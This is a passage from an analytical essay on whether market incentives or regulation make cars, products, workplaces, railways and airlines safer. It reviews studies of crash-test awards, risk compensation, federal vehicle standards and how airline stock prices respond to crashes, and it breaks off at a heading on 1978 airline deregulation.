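*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses a much more careful design. IIHS gives its best performers an award called Top Safety Pick and changes the requirements almost every year. For example, one of the eight tests didn't count toward the award in 2018, but in 2019 a car needed at least an acceptable result in it. Two cars with identical test results can therefore differ in whether they received the award, depending on that year's rules. Duong and Scott compared such cars using new-vehicle registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, allowing for the usual popularity of each model, and of each make in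 each city and year.

The award raised demand for a model by about 11%. As a check, the study tested whether meeting the award rules of earlier years affected sales of the same cars, and found no noticeable effect. Some of the 11% may be due to carmakers and dealers promoting a car harder once it has an award to advertise.

This is good evidence that carmakers earn a reward for safety, even though it doesn't measure a higher price. Carmakers have already announced their list prices when the awards come out, so the reward comes as extra sales. Suppose, with an invented profit, that a carmaker earns $2,000 on each car. If it spends c more dollars per car to win the award and sells 11% more, it comes out ahead when

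1.11 × (2,000 − c) > 2,000

which means that it can spend up to about $198 per car. If its rivals all win the award too, the extra sales presumably shrink, but a carmaker that drops out would still lose customers to them.

Duong and Scott held the test results constant, so buyers were responding to the award itself, which added no information about the car beyond the detailed results. An award can therefore sell cars without making them safer, and whether it leads buyers to safer cars depends on how well the people who give it choose their tests.

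The categories are also crude. In *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) give the example of two cars in side-crash tests, one with a pillar pushed 12.4 centimeters into the cabin and the other 12.5. Only the first car gets the top score, though their occupants are about equally safe. Cars with the same score can also differ considerably in safety. Liu and colleagues combined the raw test measurements with death records to give every model a continuous score. They then used five years of US sales to estimate how buyers trade safety against price and other features, and simulated what people would buy if they saw the finer score.

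In the simulation, buyers switched to safer models and deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year. This assumes that people would give a number as much attention as they give a badge, which is far from certain. The simulation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Liu and colleagues argue that carmakers would have to cut back on safety a great deal to cancel the gain, but they couldn't estimate how carmakers would respond.

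### Design to the test

Carmakers responded to the ratings that IIHS published. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a conference paper, reports that they redesigned unusually many models in 1995, apparently to prepare for a test that IIHS had announced. It also finds that among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the IIHS test than older ones, but that results improved steadily among cars designed afterward.

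On this measure, protection in off-center crashes had not improved, even though buyers had been able to reward it for decades. This counts against the view that word of mouth and reputation were already making cars safer. It counts equally against regulators, because federal standards had been in force since 1968. The federal crash test was also running, but it used a full head-on collision, and a car that does well in that test can still do poorly in an off-center crash.

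Cars improved quickly once the ratings existed. IIHS rated about half of all vehicles marginal or poor in 1995, but practically every vehicle since the 2013 model year has earned a good rating in the original test. Federal ratings also rose. Public Citizen, a consumer group, noted that 30% of the 1979 models tested earned four or five stars for protecting the driver, compared with 88% of the 2003 models, so the stars no longer distinguished cars very well. A rating program has to keep adding harder tests, or carmakers will have no higher rating to aim for.

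The harder test of 2012 led 13 manufacturers to change the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS ran that test only on the driver's side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan 2016) describes an experiment in which IIHS engineers then crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough for a good rating.

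IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that the front of the Toyota RAV4 crumpled up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and that its door came open. The Nissan Rogue's door pillar tore off. Once engineers removed the bumper covers, both cars looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides but did much worse on the passenger's, where it would have rated marginal. Its sales had risen 14% after its good result three years earlier. Buyers could not have known that the result covered only one front seat, and even an engineer who removed the bumper cover might not have noticed that the passenger's side was less protective.

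Part of this has an innocent explanation, since every car has a driver, many have no passenger, and IIHS itself had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first. But a spot check by the engineers is strong evidence that testing also mattered. They crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in the older, 40% test, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of the same models in countries that drive on the left, where the driver sits on that side and safety organizations run the older test. Protection was often uneven in the newer test, which only IIHS ran and had until then run only on the driver's side.

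IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Liu and colleagues found that the vehicles it tested that year averaged 2.3 out of 4 on the passenger's side and 3.4 on the driver's.

The back seat had the same problem. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) covers 15 small SUVs, all with good ratings in the original frontal test. When the institute put a second dummy behind the driver, two earned a good rating and nine were poor. Carmakers had fitted the front seats with airbags and belts that tighten in a crash, but had done this much less often in the rear. In vehicles from the 2007 model year onward, a belted passenger in the back has been 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in front, mostly because the front seats improved so much.

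Liu and colleagues found two further signs that carmakers design cars to score well in crash tests. In the side-impact test, some measurements cluster just inside the limit for a better score. Newer designs also have lower driver death rates, but the researchers could no longer detect this improvement after controlling for measurements from two IIHS crash tests. Any improvements that the tests don't capture were too small to show up in the data.

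### Weight and the other driver

Crash-test ratings show buyers how well a car protects the people inside it, but they do nothing about the risk it poses to others. Protecting occupants conflicts most sharply with protecting others over weight, because a heavier car tends to protect its own occupants better in a crash and do more harm to the people it hits.

In a collision between two vehicles, extra weight protects the occupants of the heavier one and endangers those in the other. Duong and Scott measured the effect in Texas crash records, using differences in the weight of the opposing vehicle because drivers don't choose which vehicle hits them. Each additional 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the chance of a death in the vehicle it hit by about 31%. They cite two earlier studies, by Jacobsen and by Anderson and Auffhammer, that put the increase at 46% to 47%. The vehicles in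 Anderson and Auffhammer's study had an average model year of 1992, and Duong and Scott suggest that newer cars protect people better when something heavy hits them.

In absolute terms, about 11 in 10,000 vehicles in their sample of two-vehicle crashes had a death on board, and the extra 1,000 pounds adds 3.4 to that number in the other vehicle. If the heavier vehicle's own occupants gain as much as the others lose, as Duong and Scott assume, the choice facing two drivers looks like this:

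| Deaths per 10,000 crashes between A and B | In A's vehicle | In B's vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive standard vehicles | 11 | 11 |
| Only A's is 1,000 pounds heavier | 7.6 | 14.4 |
| Only B's is 1,000 pounds heavier | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| Both are 1,000 pounds heavier | 11 | 11 |

Each of two drivers is safer in a heavier vehicle, whatever the other drives. If both buy heavier vehicles, they face the same risk as before and pay more for fuel. Economists call this an arms race. Perfectly informed buyers would make it worse, because the better people understand the advantage of weight, the more of it they will buy.

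American crash-test ratings don't account for the protection that extra weight gives. Driving a car into a fixed barrier imitates a collision with a car of equal weight, so a heavy vehicle gains nothing from its mass. NHTSA warns buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other. A small car with five stars may protect its occupants less in a real crash than a large pickup with four.

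Duong and Scott asked what would happen if the ratings gave buyers complete safety information. In their model, people would respond to a 100-pound increase in the average vehicle's weight by buying vehicles 7 pounds heavier, and the added deaths among other drivers would cost about $213 million a year. They conclude that the public is better off with the less complete rating. The feedback they estimate is fairly weak, since each round of added weight is 7% as large as the one before, so the original 100 pounds would grow to about 108. But this estimate covers only the effect of changing the ratings. People already buy large vehicles partly because they feel safe in them, and Duong and Scott acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how much one buyer's choice influences the next.

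Pedestrians can't protect themselves by buying a larger vehicle. IIHS researchers have found that vehicles with tall or blunt front ends are more likely to kill the people they hit than those with short, sloping ones. A lower hood protects strangers rather than the buyer, and none of the demand studies suggests that many buyers pay for that protection.

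## Did regulation speed up falling accident rates? Cars, workplaces and household products

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 led to mandatory standards for basic equipment in new cars, unlike crash-test ratings, which leave a carmaker free to sell a badly rated car. The standards required seat belts for every occupant, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. American roads are far safer per mile than they were in 1966, but they had been getting safer for decades before that, and economists still disagree about whether the law made any difference.

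### The sceptics' case

Semmens and Kresich (1987), in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, plotted American road deaths per mile on a logarithmic scale, where a constant percentage decline appears as a straight line. From 1925 to 1985 the rate fell from about 18 deaths per 100 million miles to about 3, staying close to a line that drops 3% a year. The decline didn't speed up when the federal standards began. Death rates also fall in countries with very different laws as they acquire more cars, a pattern known as Smeed's law. Semmens and Kresich suspect that the decline would have happened without the standards, and that drivers spent billions on equipment with no significant effect.

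Leonard Evans, a physicist who studied traffic safety for General Motors, makes a similar comparison in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* (Evans, 2004). He points out that deaths per mile fell by more between 1921 and 1956, when there were no federal standards for cars, than in the 35 years after the 1966 law, a decline that the law's admirers cite in its favor. Official figures show a fall of 75% in the earlier period and 73% in the later one.

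Semmens and Kresich accept that seat belts help the wearer in a crash, but they question whether a measure that works in one crash, or at one intersection, reduces total harm once people adjust to it. They cite a study of Milwaukee intersections that had 520 accidents in the three years before the city installed traffic lights and 522 in the three years after. Right-angle collisions fell by 34%, but several other kinds rose by about as much.

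### The trend test with official figures

A straight line on a chart is only a rough test, and the federal data allow a better one. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration, gives deaths and miles driven for every year since 1900. The last year before the standards applied was 1967, when there were 5.35 deaths per 100 million miles. If the average percentage change since 1925, when the rate was 16.98, had continued, the rate in 1980 would have been

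5.35 × (5.35/16.98)^(13/42) = 3.74

because 42 years separate 1925 from 1967, and 13 more lead to 1980. The actual rate in 1980 was 3.35, about 10% lower than predicted. Other periods give very different answers.

| Years used for the trend | Change per year | Predicted rate in 1980 | Actual rate (3.35) compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–1967 | −2.7% | 3.74 | 10% lower |
| 1947–1967 | −2.2% | 3.99 | 16% lower |
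| 1956–1967 | −1.1% | 4.63 | 28% lower |
| 1961–1967 | +1.4% | 6.42 | 48% lower |
| 1925–1961 | −3.4% | 2.56 | 31% higher |

The estimated effect of the standards depends on how the early 1960s are treated. The death rate reached a low of 4.92 in 1961 and then rose to 5.50 in 1966, which helped to get the law passed. Starting the trend in 1961 means assuming that the rise would have continued, and gives an estimate that the standards prevented about 47,000 deaths in 1980 alone. If the trend instead ends in 1961, the assumption is that the rise would have reversed itself, and there were 12,000 more deaths than the trend predicts.

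The first two rows are the most defensible, since they use the most years and leave none out. But 1980 may be a bad year to end on, because the rate fell by 14% in 1974, which Evans attributes to the oil embargo and the lower speeds that came with it. Ending in 1973 puts the actual rate 7% below the 1925 trend and 10% below the 1947 trend. Those gaps are compatible with a modest benefit from either the standards or the interstate highways that opened in the same years.

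The choice of measure matters nearly as much. Total deaths did not improve between 1966, when there were 50,894, and 1980, when there were 51,091, although Americans drove 65% more. In 1980, deaths per registered vehicle were 24% below their 1925–1967 trend, while deaths per mile were 10% below theirs. Semmens and Kresich prefer deaths per head of population, which stood at 19 per 100,000 in 1985, the same as in 1925. That rate is a fair measure of how many people the roads kill, but not of how dangerous a car is, because it can rise simply because people drive more. It has also fallen since they wrote, to 15.6 in 1994, according to NHTSA's *Fatalities and Fatality Rates, 1994*.

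### Peltzman's counterfactual

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to improve on simply extending a trend line. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) and a journal article published the same year made him the best-known sceptic of safety rules. His method had four steps.

He began with a list of things other than car design that might affect road deaths. It included people's incomes, the cost of having an accident, alcohol consumption, driving speeds and the proportion of young people, plus a trend for gradual improvements that he couldn't measure. Next, he fitted an equation to the years from 1947 to 1965, before the standards:

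ln(death rate) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c·year

Each x is one of the measured influences, and each b shows how closely the death rate had followed it. Third, he put the actual incomes, speeds and so on for 1966 to 1972 into the equation to predict what the death rate would have been if cars had not changed. Last, he compared that prediction with the real death rate.

The two were about equal. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), an interview with the university's business school, Peltzman recalls that he asked his research assistant to estimate the regulation's benefit and that the assistant couldn't find any.

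Engineers had good evidence that the devices protected people in crashes, so the result needed explaining. Peltzman attributed it to risk compensation, in which users take more risk because a device protects them, cancelling part of its benefit. A driver who is less likely to be hurt in a crash risks less by driving fast, following closely or taking chances at intersections. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman found that deaths among vehicle occupants fell while deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose.

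An invented example shows how much more recklessly people would have to drive to cancel the benefit of safety equipment. Suppose crashes kill 40,000 occupants and 10,000 pedestrians a year, and new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20%. If nobody changes how they drive, 8,000 fewer occupants die. Crashes of every kind would have to rise by 19% to bring total deaths back to 50,000. About 38,100 occupants and 11,900 pedestrians would then die, so occupants would still be slightly safer than before, but pedestrians, who got no new equipment, would be less safe. If crashes rise by only 10%, total deaths fall by 3,800, roughly half the reduction engineers would have predicted.

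Risk compensation can offset part of a safety gain without cancelling all of it. David Henderson, who wrote the Econlib piece and heard Peltzman first present the results, makes this point. He adds that drivers benefit from getting somewhere sooner, which a count of deaths leaves out. He also cites a study of NASCAR racing in which drivers did compensate for a compulsory head-and-neck restraint, with more accidents per race, but the restraint still almost eliminated serious injuries to them.

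### The replies to Peltzman

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* argued that Peltzman had chosen some of his variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and included several that moved together. When these early critics reconstructed his equations, they found them too unstable to predict anything. This is a serious charge because his whole result rests on a prediction. With 19 years of data and half a dozen influences that mostly rose together after the war, many different equations fit the past about equally well but give different predictions for 1972.

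Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, rejected both Peltzman's theory and his statistics. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) concludes that the evidence on how people drive doesn't support a "demand for risk". *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) uses data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to compare cars built under different standards, allowing for their type and age. It estimates that the federal standards prevented 37,000 deaths in 1975–1978, about 16% of the number expected without them. The regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the reverse of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

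Other economists re-estimated the model with more years or better data:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some risk compensation, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to swamp it. This favors regulation.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used a richer data set and found that the standards had reduced deaths, with little or no compensation. This favors regulation more strongly.
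- Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, found compensation large enough to leave only a modest net benefit, though they couldn't measure it precisely. This is closer to Peltzman.

Chirinko and Harper also showed that the answer depends heavily on the equation's mathematical form, which may explain why competent researchers kept reaching different answers.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav avoided much of this in 2003 by studying mandatory seat belt laws. States passed these laws at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare each state with others that had not yet acted. They found that belt use reduced deaths, and they found no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless, which counts against Peltzman. Their estimate of the benefit was still well below the one that NHTSA was using.

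Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that all such studies use totals for a state or country, which can't show who buys the safer cars. If careful drivers buy them first, the studies credit the equipment with the effect of the drivers' caution. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 moved to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Careful drivers were more likely to buy either device. After accounting for this, the researchers found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had offset the extra safety by driving faster.

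The inference is weak for airbags. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and between 12% and 32% of the cars had airbags, depending on the year. Three or four of those accidents would normally have involved a car with an airbag, so a device that prevented a fifth of injuries would have removed less than one accident from the data. If drivers had become more reckless, collisions should also have increased, since airbags don't prevent them, but the study detected no increase. The result for antilock brakes is stronger evidence, because better brakes should reduce collisions and the sample contained hundreds of them. But Winston and colleagues note that some drivers may not have known how to use the brakes.

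Peltzman now describes his 1975 paper as "a primitive piece of work" and says he would tell an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect. He is roughly right, though Robertson is an exception. Most later estimates fall between no compensation and complete compensation, and those from better-designed studies seem to fall toward the low end.

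Maheshri and Winston, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, have since criticized the research on both sides. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026), they object that most of it relies on police reports, which exist only when there has been a crash. A researcher who compares belted and unbelted people in crashes might find that belts halve the risk of death, but could not tell from that whether belts changed the number of crashes. Driving simulators are flawed too, because nobody can die in one and so drivers lack the usual reason to be careful. Maheshri and Winston think that totals for states or countries can give credible answers, but only when something close to a natural experiment is available. They conclude that governments should be slow to require automated driving features based on such studies. An equally good conclusion would be that governments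 should introduce requirements at different times in different places, so that researchers can measure the effect.

### What 613,501 lives saved means

The federal government's estimate uses this kind of crash data. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, written for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) estimates that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

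Kahane combines evaluations of each safety device instead of fitting a trend. In one example, he takes 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars of 1960 design. An energy-absorbing steering column would prevent 12.1% of these deaths, leaving 879. A lap and shoulder belt would prevent 42% of those, leaving 510, and an airbag would prevent 25.3% of the remainder, leaving 381. He runs this calculation backward to infer that if 381 belted drivers died in modern cars, 1,000 would have died in the same crashes without the equipment.

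Peltzman would dispute the assumption that the same crashes would have happened in cars from 1960. If people drive less carefully in safer cars, some of those crashes wouldn't have happened, and the estimate is too high.

The total also includes lives saved without regulation, although people sometimes quote it as a measure of what regulation achieved. It counts belts that drivers bought as an option in 1960, equipment that carmakers fitted before a standard required it, and improvements that no standard has ever required, such as devices that tighten the belt in a crash. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was on sale years before it became compulsory. Measuring a rule's effect requires knowing when carmakers would have fitted the device without it. If a rule puts a device in every car five years early, it accounts only for the lives saved in those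 five years.

Still, the study contains the best answer to the sceptics' straight-line argument. Kahane splits the fall in occupant deaths per mile into two factors, one for vehicles and one for everything else, such as roads, medical care, drunk-driving laws and the age of drivers. Multiplying the two gives the overall death rate.

| Index (1960 = about 100) | 1960 | 1983 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
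| Risk due to the vehicle | 100 | 87 | 44 |
| Everything else | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Occupant deaths per mile | 100 | 44 | 19 |

The death rate fell at a fairly steady pace, by about 3.5% a year before 1983 and 2.9% a year afterward, but the main cause of the decline changed. Before 1983, most of the improvement came from outside the car. After 1983, those outside improvements were running out, and the rate would have fallen by only about 0.6% a year if vehicles had stopped getting safer.

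A sceptic could argue that drivers canceled out the benefit of the new equipment by taking more risks. "Everything else", which is what remains after Kahane subtracts his estimate for vehicles, stopped improving at about the time that vehicles began improving quickly. Kahane points instead to an aging population and to people moving to outer suburbs, where they drive farther and faster. His figures can't settle which explanation is right. The only abrupt change in his vehicle index came between 1984 and 1988, when states began requiring people to wear seat belts and millions of them buckled belts that had been in their cars for years. Those laws clearly mattered, though they applied to drivers rather than carmakers.

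### Comparing countries

Evans's comparison of American roads with other countries' roads gives some reason to doubt that American rules worked well. The United States had the world's lowest death rate per vehicle until the mid-1960s but ranked sixteenth by 2002. Between 1979 and 2002, annual road deaths fell by 16% in the United States, 46% in Britain, 50% in Canada and 51% in Australia. Averaging several measures, Evans estimated that about 200,000 Americans died because their country didn't match the other three countries' progress.

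Evans blames a policy led by lawyers who concentrated on car design, especially airbags, and neglected driver behavior. In 1977 NHTSA justified an airbag requirement by claiming that airbags would cut deaths by 40%. Evans puts the true figure at about 12% for people without belts, and notes that airbags had killed 144 children by mid-2003.

Robertson (2014), in *Science and Public Health Principles Used to Reduce Road Deaths*, objects that Evans compares national trends without adjusting for changes in risk factors. The comparison also depends on the starting year. Between 1960 and 1978, the period in which the first federal standards came in, deaths rose by 38% in the United States, 65% in Canada and 50% in Australia. Only Britain did better than the United States, with a fall of 2%.

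The gap has lasted, whatever its cause. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compares 28 high-income countries from 2013 to 2022. Road deaths per head rose by 22.5% in the United States and fell by a median of 19.4% in the others. The American pedestrian death rate rose by 50%.

This reflects badly on American regulators, but it gives little support for relying on buyers to make cars safer, because the countries that overtook the United States also regulated cars. Evans argues that America chose the wrong things to regulate.

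### Bottle caps, bicycles and workplaces

*Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), by Viscusi, an economist who specializes in risk, reported something like risk compensation outside driving. American rules in the 1970s required caps that children can't easily open on aspirin and some other products. Poisonings from those products showed no downward shift afterward. Viscusi attributed this partly to parents who left the caps off. He also found more poisonings from related products that had no safety caps. He argued that the caps made parents less careful about medicines in general, which he called a "lulling effect".

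Viscusi also looked for an effect of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, and found none he could measure reliably. He didn't conclude that the agency was useless. Its rules covered a small part of the problem, so a real benefit could be too small to see in national accident figures.

Magat and Moore (1995), in *Consumer Product Safety Regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom*, studied the safety standards for one product, the bicycle, and got a different answer. As the share of bicycles in use that met the standards rose, accident rates fell by a small but statistically significant amount in both countries and across a range of ages. They attribute this result to studying a longer run of years and to focusing on a specific standard rather than a whole agency, as earlier studies had.

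Research on workplaces followed a similar course. A sponsor of the 1970 act that created OSHA, the workplace safety agency, predicted that injuries would fall by "fifty percent or something like that" by 1980, according to a Cato Institute article. No such drop occurred, and Viscusi found no significant effect on injuries in OSHA's first few years. A later study of the California lottery described in the opening section found 9% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces.

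Both findings can be true. If inspectors visit 2% of workplaces in a year and injuries there fall by 9%, the national total falls by less than 0.2%, which is too little to detect in a national trend. The early studies were therefore poor evidence about whether inspections work, though they were good evidence against the promised 50% reduction.

Inspections may also influence workplaces that inspectors never visit, an effect the lottery would miss. From 2009 OSHA issued press releases naming employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) compared workplaces near employers fined just above the cutoff with those near employers fined just below it. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance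 as much as one press release did. This effect is hard to classify as regulation-driven or market-driven, because employers presumably feared for their reputations, but OSHA had found and publicized the violations.

### Railways after 1980

American railways provide some of the better evidence for the optimists. In 1980 Congress freed them to set most of their own prices and made it easier for them to abandon unprofitable lines. Train accidents per mile fell by more than half in the following decade, although critics of such deregulation had feared that competition would force companies to skimp on maintenance.

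The likely reason is that the old price controls had made the railways poor. Several went bankrupt in the 1970s, and many had put off repairs until trains derailed on worn-out track. A derailment wrecks the railway's own trains and delays its customers' freight, so a railway that can afford to fix its track has good reason to do so. This fits the condition that sellers must have future business and assets to lose for markets to deliver safety.

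But Congress had removed controls on prices and routes while leaving the federal safety rules for track and equipment in force. The accident rate had also begun to fall shortly before the act, and some of the improvement came from closing lines in poor condition, which lowers the average accident rate without making the remaining lines safer. The railways' record shows that a rule that leaves a company short of money can lead to deaths, but it doesn't show what railways would have done without safety inspectors.

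### What a null result can show

Peltzman was looking for a small effect in noisy data. Suppose new cars are 15% less deadly than old ones, and drivers replace a tenth of the fleet each year. The death rate then falls by an extra 1.5% a year, or 7.5% by the end of 1972, five years after the standards took effect. Between 1947 and 1967, the yearly change in deaths per mile ranged from a 9% fall to a 4% rise. An effect of 1.5% a year is easy to miss among swings of that size, especially when incomes, roads and the number of teenage drivers are changing too.

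Kahane's figures suggest that the true effect was small at first. He estimates that all vehicle improvements together had reduced risk by less than 10% by 1975, because many cars built before the standards were still on the road. Supporters of the belt standards had predicted that occupant deaths would fall by 10% to 25% by 1972, so Peltzman had good reason to doubt them even if the standards worked.

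A null result in a national trend can therefore rule out a large and sudden benefit, but it can't distinguish a useless device from a useful one that drivers offset by taking more risks, or from one that carmakers were about to install anyway. A government should drop a useless rule, but if drivers are compensating it might do better to enforce speed limits, and if carmakers are only slow it has to decide how much it is worth to have the device a few years sooner. Peltzman has moved some way toward this last view. *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (Peltzman, 2007) argues that unregulated progress often produces the benefits a regulation was meant to bring, "though more slowly and quietly". The delay matters a good deal in road safety because people are killed in the meantime.

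Governments were building better roads and licensing drivers throughout the long decline before 1966, so that decline isn't evidence that customer demand made cars safer, either.

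## Airlines and aircraft: visible disasters, price deregulation and the 737 MAX

Customers should find it easier to punish an unsafe airline than an unsafe carmaker. An airliner crash is national news within hours, the public knows which airline was flying, and investigators publish the cause. Passengers are also easily frightened. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the economics of airline safety, counts 51 front-page stories in the *New York Times* about the dangers of commercial jets in the year from October 1988, and 4 about the dangers of cars. When psychologists surveyed attitudes to 30 common risks in 1978, flying aroused more dread than handguns or motorcycles.

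Yet airlines almost never advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, gives several reasons: crashes are so rare that a good record may just be luck, mentioning them may put people off flying altogether, and the safety records of most big American airlines are statistically indistinguishable. Passengers can probably recognize a notoriously bad airline but can't rank the others, so a crash may scare them off flying in general as well as off the airline responsible.

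### Why the early industry wanted federal rules

In the early 1920s American pilots needed no license and nobody inspected their aircraft. Stunt flyers known as barnstormers had 179 accidents in 1923, which killed 85 people. Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the barnstormers fought federal licensing but aircraft manufacturers wanted it, because people who associated flying with death wouldn't buy airline tickets. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the manufacturers' urging, putting the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and enforcing traffic rules.

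A careful company could not protect itself from the effects of a careless company's crash. Savage cites later figures from Taiwan, where an airline that had a crash between 1981 and 1999 lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, while traffic on other airlines fell by about 5%. If ten airlines were the same size and all the losses lasted equally long, the nine that hadn't crashed would together lose about twice as many customers as the one that had.

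Airlines share a reputation, so a crash at one can cause losses at the others. An airline has no reason to count those losses when it decides how much to spend on maintenance, and it may spend less than the airlines as a group would want. A rule that binds all of them solves this problem, as it might for nuclear power companies, which also share a reputation.

The rate of fatal accidents per mile in the 1930s was about a tenth of what it had been in the late 1920s. The act can't explain the whole drop, because aircraft also improved greatly in those years. It is hard to treat regulation and market pressure as opposites here, because the companies asked for rules in order to win customers.

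### How much a crash costs an airline

As in the earlier models, the more an airline stands to lose from a crash, the more it will spend on precautions. Insurers pay for the wrecked aircraft and most of the compensation, so the airline's own losses come mainly from lost customers and higher premiums in later years.

Economists have estimated these losses from share prices. If investors expect a crash to reduce an airline's future profits, its shares should fall relative to the rest of the market. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days, a loss of roughly $12 million in 1990 dollars. The harm to society is much larger. If a life is worth between $1.5 million and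 $4 million, as *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) assumes, a crash that kills 100 people costs society at least $150 million.

Borenstein and Zimmerman also compared each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic that a statistical model predicted. They found almost no loss of passengers after crashes from 1960 to 1977. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the estimated loss was 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, most of it within two months, but the estimate is so uncertain that there may have been no loss. The traffic results are also hard to reconcile with the share-price results. The missing passengers would have been worth over $100 million in revenue per crash, far more than the fall in share value, and the airlines that lost the most revenue weren't the ones whose shares fell furthest.

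Market punishment encourages safety more if it falls on careless airlines and spares unlucky ones. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) divided 56 crashes by fault. After the 34 crashes that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell about 2.3%, or $31 million, over two days. After the 22 in which the airline was not at fault, they fell about half as much. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors don't punish blameless airlines. Rose is more cautious because the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

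Mitchell and Maloney estimated that an airline at fault paid about $10 million more in insurance premiums, which accounted for between a third and a half of its fall in share value. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that the rest of the fall gives airlines much reason to improve. They attribute the share-price movements to investors trading for short-term gains.

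A weak reaction to a crash doesn't prove that reputation is a weak deterrent, as Rose points out, because passengers may learn very little from one crash. Suppose one airline in ten is careless and twice as likely to crash as the others. After a crash, the probability that the airline involved is careless rises from 10% to 18%, and a passenger's expected risk on its next flight rises by only about 7%, so a well-informed passenger would hardly change her plans. Airlines might still avoid carelessness because they fear what passengers would do if they had proof of it. But the reaction would also be small if passengers paid no attention, so crash studies can't show whether reputation deters carelessness strongly or not at all.

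The evidence on aircraft manufacturers is similarly uncertain. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, the shares of its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% in four days. They lost another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, grounded every DC-10. Investors may have feared lost customers, repairs that the FAA could order, or both. Researchers checked 18 routes and found no systematic tendency among passengers to avoid the DC-10 in the six months after the crash.

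After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, bookings on DC-10 flights fell about a third below normal in the first two weeks. Within eight weeks they had almost recovered, and the manufacturer's shares did no worse than the market.

### Profits and accidents

An airline that is short of money may care less about its future reputation, as in the reputation formula, or may simply be unable to afford new aircraft and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested for this using records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study models an airline's expected number of accidents in a year as

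departures × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where the x's include the previous year's operating margin, the airline's experience and the length of its flights. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking the cost of an accident for its cause. When the margin was 5 percentage points higher, an airline had about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones.

The link between lower profits and more accidents was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. Rose found no sign of it among the largest, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because the FAA watched them more closely. Most of the data come from before 1978, and Savage suggests that the result may partly reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could buy safer jets sooner.

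A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found, according to Brigham Young University, that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. If that is right, the risk is highest at airlines close to their usual profits, where managers might be tempted to cut costs to reach a target.

### Price deregulation in 1978

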